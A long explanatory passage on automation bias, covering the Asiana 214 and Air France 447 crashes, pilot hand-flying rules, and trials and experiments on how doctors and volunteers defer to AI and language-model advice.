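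RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, cites a more recent survey by IATA, the airlines' trade association, in which a significant number of pilots said their handling skills had declined. Self-reports can't show how large the decline was. The advisory also states that pilots must develop confidence in their ability to fly by hand, but Casner and colleagues didn't measure confidence. The best evidence about confidence comes from an accident after which investigators asked the pilot how he had felt.

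### The last 84 seconds of Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The captain flying it had 9,684 flight hours, but he was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only about 33 hours on scheduled flights. The captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot sat behind them and observed.

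Construction had shut down the airport's glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots whether they are above or below the correct path to the runway. Without it, the trainee had to make a visual approach, judging the descent from the view outside and from other instruments. He had not done this in a 777 outside the simulator.

The crew let the aircraft get too high. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives a rule of thumb the pilots could have used: the correct path loses about 300 feet per nautical mile. At 6.3 miles from the runway, they should have been at about 1,900 feet. They were at about 2,600 feet, yet they slowed their descent at that point.

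Shortly afterwards, the trainee followed normal procedure and set the control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. To descend faster, he then selected a mode called flight level change, in which the automation flies the aircraft to the altitude on the panel. He had apparently forgotten that this altitude was now above him, and the aircraft began to climb.

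The pilot flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it stays on but doesn't move the levers or control the speed. HOLD appeared on the pilots' displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed, according to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

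The crew then missed an accidental chance to recover. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors on a visual approach and then turning one back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have started controlling the speed again, but the instructor switched off only the trainee's.

The table gives the rest of the sequence, based on flight-recorder data from the full report, as reproduced in a case study of the crash by Albright, a pilot. The target landing speed was 137 knots.

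| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | about 1,550 ft | 172 knots | The trainee selects flight level change |
| 77 | about 1,400 ft | about 167 knots | Levers reach idle and the autothrottle goes into HOLD |
| 35 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed is on target but still falling |
| 18 | 200 ft | about 120 knots | The instructor, as he later recalled, sees the low speed |
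| 11 | 124 ft | 114 knots | An alert sounds |
| 7 | about 90 ft | about 110 knots | The instructor calls "speed" and adds power |
| 3 | 39 ft | 103 knots | The stall warning activates |

At 500 feet, Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing because the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700 and its engines were idling. A quick look would have suggested that the approach had been corrected, since the speed was right and the aircraft was only slightly too high. The crew continued, as pilots do in about 97% of unstable approaches.

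### Skill, confidence or knowledge of the system

The trainee wrongly believed that the autothrottle would always hold the selected speed, would resume after he moved the levers by hand, and would add power if the aircraft got dangerously slow. He therefore had little reason to keep checking the speed.

Many people who were better placed to understand the autothrottle had similar gaps in their knowledge. Albright's extracts describe a simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 but learned only in 2012 that the HOLD mode gave no protection against low speed. In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when a Boeing 787, which has almost the same autothrottle logic, let its speed fall. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, concluded that such misunderstandings were fairly common. However, the trainee had less excuse than this suggests, because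 two pilots who took a class with him said its instructor had warned them about the problem.

The pilot also lacked critical flying skills despite his experience, according to the NTSB staff presentation *Operational Factors*. After disconnecting the autopilot, he never trimmed the aircraft to relieve the pressure on the control column. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force, so he was less likely to feel the extra pull as the aircraft slowed. William Bramble, one of the investigators, said in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) that the mental part of managing a descent can fade when pilots always have precise guidance.

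Asiana encouraged its pilots to use all available automation, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if his 777 training had included more hand flying. This is an expert judgment about one pilot, whose skill nobody had measured earlier in his career. He may have been deskilled, losing an ability he once had as a captain on smaller aircraft, or he may never have learned to do this in a heavy one.

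The trainee told investigators that he had been "very concerned" about the visual approach, according to KQED's *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash*. Everyone else had been making visual approaches there, so he felt he couldn't say he was unable to make one. He also said he was not very confident in his knowledge of the 777's automation. He gave these answers after the crash, when he had reasons to remember his doubts, and Asiana's chief 777 pilot said he couldn't explain them. If the answers are accurate, the trainee judged his own ability fairly well but trusted the autothrottle too much.

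More confidence in his flying would therefore have removed doubts that were correct. He needed to trust those doubts enough to voice them. Near the runway, he saw the guidance lights turning red, which meant he was too low. He worried that he would fail the training flight if all four turned red, and he pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. He also felt that only the instructor could decide to abandon the landing, a feeling he attributed to Korean culture. The airline's policies on who could make that decision were inconsistent, and Rosenkrans reports that each pilot believed it was the other's responsibility.

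The instructor's delay did at least as much harm. If he remembered correctly, he saw the low speed 18 seconds before impact and thought that the autothrottle might not be working, but he didn't add power until 7 seconds before impact. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the seawall if the crew had abandoned the landing 11 seconds before impact, so he probably noticed the problem in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB attributed his delay to surprise, confused roles and poor communication, not to a lack of confidence.

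Each of the three explanations therefore accounts for a different stage of the accident. Poor control of the descent path left the aircraft too high, a false belief about the autothrottle let the speed drop unnoticed, and hesitation used up the time left to recover. The crew were also tired after a ten-hour flight. A single accident with this many causes can't show how much reliance on automation contributed, but the pilot did privately doubt himself and still left the speed to the autothrottle.

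### A sudden handover over the Atlantic

In the San Francisco crash, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed without any sound, but the crew of Air France flight 447 in 2009 knew at once that they had lost the autopilot. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while its captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft must be handled gently.

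The French investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes unsuitable control inputs, a failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and a stall that the crew never recognised. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

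According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude. They therefore can't have lost that skill through disuse, and in this they resemble the later generations of plant operators Bainbridge worried about.

The BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection, FlightGlobal reports, and said a lack of training made the problem worse. Shock may disrupt even good skills, so a pilot who can fly by hand in a planned exercise may still fail in a sudden handover. In Casner's simulator, most pilots who lost reliable airspeed worked out the cause, and all 16 survived to the end of the exercise, but half of them had repeated trouble with the stall warning. They also expected a test of some kind, while the Air France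 copilots were about three hours into a routine night flight.

### Advice to fly by hand

In January 2013, six months before the San Francisco crash, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert that encouraged more hand flying. The agency had found an increase in manual handling errors, and warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. A later FAA alert asked airlines to build manual flying into their policies, training and proficiency checks. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management, which covers hand flying, automation and monitoring, is also advisory.

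Airlines in Europe have had similar freedom. The European regulator, EASA, found that some airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

Such advice may change little if nobody checks whether airlines follow it. The DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine US airlines and reported in 2016 that the FAA couldn't readily tell how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand flying. Its inspectors also said they didn't know how to assess pilots' monitoring of an aircraft, beyond listening to what the pilots call out. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring.

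The auditors also expected opportunities for hand flying to shrink. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 precise flight procedures that use automation, and airlines need the autopilot to keep aircraft closer together at high altitude. These procedures leave pilots fewer chances to follow the FAA's advice to practise flying by hand, though they save fuel and fit more flights into the same airspace, and automation has made flying safer overall.

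Training rules are stricter. An FAA rule published in 2013, and binding on airlines since 2019, requires pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator in situations such as slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed. This covers the kind of emergency that the Air France copilots had never trained for. The rule also requires training in monitoring, but the auditors noted that it didn't require airlines to evaluate how well each pilot monitors. No comparable rule sets how much pilots must fly by hand on ordinary flights. The long-standing limits on how long pilots may go without flying don't fill this gap, because a busy airline pilot can meet them while the automation does most of the flying.

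There is little direct evidence that required practice works. In Casner's study, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three failures no better than the other pilots did. The comparison covers very few pilots and relies on their own accounts, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to recognise little else. The Asiana trainee had also practised visual approaches in a simulator, but not a long, straight one at a speed set by air traffic control.

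The advice to fly by hand may also lead pilots to practise mainly the skill that lasts best. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map, the route and the flight director practises moving the controls. The simulator pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position and diagnosing failures, and flying this way gives little practice at either. Casner and colleagues recommend rehearsing these mental tasks separately, possibly on computer-based simulators, which earlier research suggests can maintain them. They also propose that pilots follow the automation more actively, but they question how well people can learn to do this, because it is hard to keep thinking about a system that seldom fails.

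### How far this applies to AI advice

In some ways, pilots have an easier task than people who check AI. Cockpit automation follows fixed rules, so an airline can teach its pilots exactly when the autothrottle will stop controlling the speed, whereas no manual can list the tumours that an AI program will miss. Pilots can also see from the airspeed indicator within seconds that something is wrong, but radiologists get no such feedback when they miss a cancer. Airliners also have two pilots in the cockpit, who take regular simulator checks, and investigators reconstruct accidents second by second.

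Pilots, however, have less time than radiologists to catch an error. The Asiana crew had 77 seconds between losing automatic speed control and hitting the seawall, while a radiologist can usually look at a scan again or ask a colleague. Autopilots also take away more practice than most medical AI does, so radiologists may lose less skill than pilots do.

The flight director is the closest thing in a cockpit to AI advice, because it tells pilots what to do and leaves them to do it. Pilots who follow it still fly by hand but no longer have to work out their next move from the instruments. Casner and colleagues think flying this way probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. If they are right, a radiologist who looks at each scan only to check an AI program's marks may get less practice from it than if she read it unaided.

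## Doctors advised by a language model

A flight director gives pilots one instruction at a time, which they can compare with their other instruments. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take a written account of a patient and produce possible diagnoses, the reasons for each and the tests to order next. Those steps are most of diagnosis, so a doctor who consults an LLM has to decide how far to trust a program that seems to have already done the whole job.

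### Little gain from a strong adviser

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test at the end of 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

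Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because it was more thorough. Missing answers scored nothing, and a doctor working under a time limit is more likely than a program to leave something out. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined, whereas 9 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once before. Even so, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than these doctors did, and using it hardly helped them.

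Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have closed the gap. Sánchez adds that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, and notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### Later trials

Trials since then have mostly found a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about how to treat and manage patients. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a gain of 6.5 points, but the doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer on each case.

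Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem that Goh's trial had exposed. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis, and tested it as both a first and a second opinion. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used the stronger GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one.

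| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 85% and 82% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials scored different things, so percentages in the same column can't be compared. With the model's help, doctors in the two later trials closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between their unaided scores and the model's, while doctors in Goh's trial closed about a ninth. Access to a model can therefore help doctors, but in all three trials the model alone scored higher than doctors using it.

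In the kidney trial, doctors in the GPT-5 group answered each case by themselves before seeing the model's suggestion. Only 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the group that never had the model, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally good. The GPT-5 group was less experienced, with a median of 10 years against 15, and chance may have played a part. Doctors may also have put less effort into their first answers when they knew they would see the model's suggestion.

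Written cases leave out most of what makes practice hard, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured the model but was compatible with no effect. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that even a useful model could have shown little benefit.

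### Errors planted in the advice

The doctors in these trials mostly received good advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how bad advice affects doctors trained to expect it. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models' capabilities, prompting and critical evaluation of output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half the doctors the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, they planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

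Doctors offered the unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for doctors offered the unmodified advice and 76.1% for those offered the flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, the unadjusted loss in those cases averaged about 23 points in the reasoning score and 29 points in the rate of correct top diagnoses.

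But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so some of that loss is help that the second group didn't get. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 60 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models, some with a model and some without. Bentegeac and colleagues give its scores as 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, but the figures suggest that doctors who got bad advice half the time might still have done better than doctors with no model. A doctor who followed a planted error might not have reached a good diagnosis alone either.

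Hospitals also can't learn from the trial whether AI-literacy training works. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course may have prevented some errors but not all of them.

### Holding on and giving way

Goh's doctors apparently made little use of good advice, while Qazi's were misled by bad advice. The first group may have trusted themselves too much and the second too little, but self-trust can vary from case to case, so the same doctor can make both mistakes. Imagine one who has treated hundreds of people with heart failure. She is sure that a breathless patient has it too, and dismisses the model's correct suggestion of a blood clot in the lung. Later she correctly identifies an unusual rash but feels less sure, and drops her diagnosis when the model offers a different one with a confident explanation.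 More self-trust would have helped her with the rash but not with the breathless patient, where she needed to doubt her own judgment more.

Neither trial can confirm this reading, because neither recorded what doctors thought before they saw the model's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 doctors working in dermatology across 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw one from CORA, a language model that looks up medical texts and cites passages from them. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

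The most informative decisions are those that only CORA or only the doctor got right. CORA alone was right in 171 of them, and the doctor alone in 48. The table divides these decisions by whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | Wrong doctors who took CORA's correct answer | Right doctors who kept their answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
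| No citation seemed to | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |
| All | 110 of 171 | 31 of 48 |

The group therefore made both kinds of mistake, passing up correct advice 61 times and abandoning a correct answer 17 times. Doctors ended up right in 141 of the 219 decisions. They would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer, and in 48 if they had always kept their own. Making these doctors uniformly more confident would probably have lowered their accuracy. They did keep their answer more often when it was right (65%) than when it was wrong (36%), but at these error rates the difference was too small for overriding to improve accuracy.

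Whether the doctors gave way seems to have depended on whether the model's answer came with apparent evidence. Without a supporting citation, they almost always resisted a wrong answer, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. With a citation that looked supportive, 15 of 23 gave up a correct answer. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the claim it is cited for, and these doctors had trouble telling the difference.

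Those 23 decisions are a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which citations looked convincing. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who had already begun to doubt her own answer might have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly attached good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers could settle this. The study also had no group that took a second look at each question without CORA, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from CORA.

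The kidney trial is further evidence that doctors hold on to wrong answers. In the 178 cases where GPT-5 was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, doctors ended up with a correct answer only 85 times. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This figure may overstate how well doctors resisted bad advice, because 69 appears to be the number of all correct first answers, including those that GPT-5 agreed with. The number of doctors who had to defend a right answer against a wrong one was probably much smaller.

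These results support the idea that doctors misplace their self-trust, but they don't show why doctors kept their own answers or switched to the model's. In the kidney trial, doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions reported slightly more confidence than those who didn't (a median of 7 against 6), but they were rating answers they had reached with help. Each doctor in these written-case trials answered only a handful of questions, so the results can't show whether months of such advice would make doctors less willing, or less able, to disagree with it.

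### The same bad advice from a colleague

People followed bad advice long before language models existed, so the problem may have little to do with machines. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment on AI and human sources that Sánchez describes. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 265 doctors. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 were specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with written diagnostic advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

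Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. The label made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group, though the study could have missed a modest effect. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, as did 42% of the other doctors. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but how many is unknown because no one read the X-rays without advice.

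The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but it could still mislead them. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a program may therefore learn little about whether they follow it. Doctors were also less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, but they often didn't act on this warning sign.

The label sometimes matters more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, found that doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. All the advice in this study was correct, so following it more readily could only help.

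So the weakness seems to lie in how doctors take advice generally, though how they get the advice may still matter. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, while a program can show them its answer at the start. A program can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, which no single colleague could do. And because people wrote all of the advice in the experiment, it tested the effect of labeling advice as "AI" but not the effect of the fluent arguments a language model produces.

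### Checking a conclusion and checking a mark

Doctors have gained more consistently from programs that mark images than from language models, and Sánchez suggests that this may be because marked images are easier to check. A radiologist can inspect a box on a mammogram in seconds, but a written diagnosis doesn't show a doctor where to look for a mistake. Suppose a model concludes that a breathless patient has heart failure, and cites his swollen legs, his age and his history of high blood pressure. Each statement may be true, but the diagnosis could still be wrong because the model left out a long flight the week before or gave some findings the wrong weight. To find the mistake, the doctor has to go back through the record and consider the alternatives, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself.

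Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but some of the evidence fits it. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was more convincing on X-rays where spotting the error took extra steps, such as adjusting the contrast or examining the area behind the heart. The simulated system that misled Dratsch's mammogram readers gave them a rating, which is a conclusion. Missing marks misled the NHS readers but false ones didn't, and checking for a missing mark takes a full search, as checking a conclusion does.

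Other evidence counts against it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a program, led radiologists to defer faster to the program's diagnoses, whether they were right or wrong. A doctor may take the highlighting itself as proof, even though the highlighted area is easy to inspect.

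A written explanation could work the same way. Many models now display step-by-step reasoning, but it may not match how the model reached its answer, so a doctor who finds no flaw in it hasn't necessarily checked anything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such text makes a program look like a thinker, and that people defer to the program if they also believe it knows more than they do. The paper makes a conceptual argument and includes no experiment.

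Medical experience seems to change how an AI's explanations affect diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Among lay people, fluent explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors stayed about as accurate when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong answer, and medical students deferred to wrong answers more than experienced doctors did. In Xu's account, experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

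Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. That would protect some novices, though if Xu is right it would also deprive experienced doctors of a way to catch errors, since a false reason may expose a wrong diagnosis that would have looked plausible on its own. But even the experienced doctors in Xu's study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer and explanation before forming their own view.

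## Experiments on confidence in one's own judgment

One step in the erosion argument is that relying on an AI lowers people's confidence in their own judgment. Studies of clinicians and pilots rarely measured that confidence, but psychologists have, mostly in short experiments where volunteers solve puzzles or make predictions with an AI's help.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

This research began with experiments in John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants ran a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

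In 1994 Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published a model of how operators chose between the two:

*A*(now) = *φA*(before) + *b*(*T* − *S*) + *c* + *e*

Here *A* is how much an operator uses the automation, *T* is trust in it, and *S* is self-confidence. *φ* reflects how far people stick with what they were just doing, and *b* reflects how strongly the difference between trust and self-confidence affects them. *c* is each person's standing preference, and *e* is random variation. People generally used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise took over.

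In this model, how often people defer to an AI depends only on the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. Suppose a radiologist rates her trust in a program at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in her own reading at 6. She will defer more if her trust rises to 10, and the increase will be the same if her self-confidence falls to 4 instead. A hospital that notices her deferring more often can't tell from that alone whether her self-confidence has fallen.

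The model describes how self-confidence affects reliance. The erosion argument also needs an effect in the other direction, from reliance to self-confidence.

### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found such an effect among people solving chess puzzles. Their data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), cover 100 people and 30 puzzles. On each puzzle, people chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to accept it. For some participants, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last 10. For the others, the AI was often wrong at first and then improved.

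When the AI performed badly, people became less confident in themselves. They had accepted some of the bad moves it suggested, and they blamed themselves when they learned the result was wrong. Whether they accepted its next suggestion then depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI, so they kept relying on it despite its poor advice.

Feedback on moves chosen by an AI can mislead a chess player about her own skill, as an invented example shows. A player who finds the right move half the time follows an AI that finds it one time in five. Over ten puzzles, she is told eight times that she was wrong. If she takes this as a measure of her own skill, she will think she finds the right move only 20% of the time and have even less reason to reject the AI's next move.

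Of the experiments on this question, this one gives the clearest evidence that AI advice can erode self-trust. But the erosion was caused by a bad AI, and the argument that AI advice erodes self-trust is mainly about good AIs. The effect also depended on quick feedback, which radiologists seldom get. Participants had the AI's help on every puzzle, so the experiment didn't test whether they stayed less confident when they played alone.

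People may misread feedback in other kinds of work too. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes designers who misread feedback about both the AI's ability and their own. Confidence in the AI made them more likely to accept its input, and self-confidence made them less likely to, as Lee and Moray's model would predict.

### Confidence that follows the AI's

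A better AI seems to make most people more confident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and said each time how likely they were to be right. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

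People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it. Most had started out less confident than the AI, so their confidence rose, but it fell for some who had started out more confident. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the gap between a person's average confidence and the AI's narrowed compared with the first 40 predictions.

| | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
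| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Those not told whether they were right | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Those told after every prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

The effect was much the same whether the AI advised people, worked with them as an equal or made the decisions while they watched. Watching is close to what many overseers do. Overseers also often work without prompt feedback, and the change clearly lasted into the final 40 predictions among people who got no feedback.

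Participants' accuracy didn't change, so for most of them the extra confidence was unjustified. About three-quarters were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, and the closer their confidence came to the AI's, the worse their calibration was. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the end accuracy and confidence were almost unrelated (0.03).

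Among people the AI advised, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct answers, accepted fewer of its wrong ones and were less accurate overall. Since the AI was right far more often than they were, losing some confidence would probably have helped them, which is the reverse of what the erosion argument predicts.

Nobody in the experiment made all 120 predictions without an AI, so part of the change could have come from practice or from getting used to the rating scale. The AI also always expressed about the same average confidence. If people copy an adviser's confidence, an AI that sounded only 55% sure might have lowered theirs, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

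### Surer and more often wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, whereas the AI in Li's study was usually right. The experiments asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that a fairly weak language model would get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

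In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The figures were 44% and 3% in a repeat, and 35% and 1% when the advice appeared automatically. Only the third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of its participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

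| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right, but with it, their confidence was more than 50 percentage points too high. The AI supplied hardly any correct answers, and when no money was at stake, using it reduced the share of questions people got right by about two-thirds. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

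The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but participants didn't know it was. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had reason to expect a correct answer, and the stronger models the researchers tried often got most of these questions right. Participants may have been relying on a reasonable estimate of how accurate AI is in general, when this AI was unusually inaccurate. That would still be dangerous in an overseer, who has to notice when an AI is less reliable than usual.

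People with 10 cents at stake consulted the AI slightly less often (4.9 times in six questions, down from 5.4) and were right more often. So some of them still had useful judgment and used it when they had a reason to.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritically accepting an AI's answer instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from giving part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, while continuing to think. Their three experiments had a total of 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5.

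Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The table gives the share of puzzles that participants solved, whether or not they consulted the chatbot.

| | No AI available | AI gave correct answers | AI gave wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
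| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When people in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. That figure overstates how much they deferred to it, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% better measures the harm, though it is averaged over all cases, including the nearly half in which people never consulted the chatbot.

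In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce surrender. But people with pay and feedback also did much better without the AI, and wrong advice led both groups to miss a little over a quarter of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one puzzle without the AI.

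In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Accuracy rose by only about five points, because about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers weren't detectably less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

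Part of the reason may be how chatbots present their answers. Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), says that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". A model that sometimes declined to answer would signal some doubt. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

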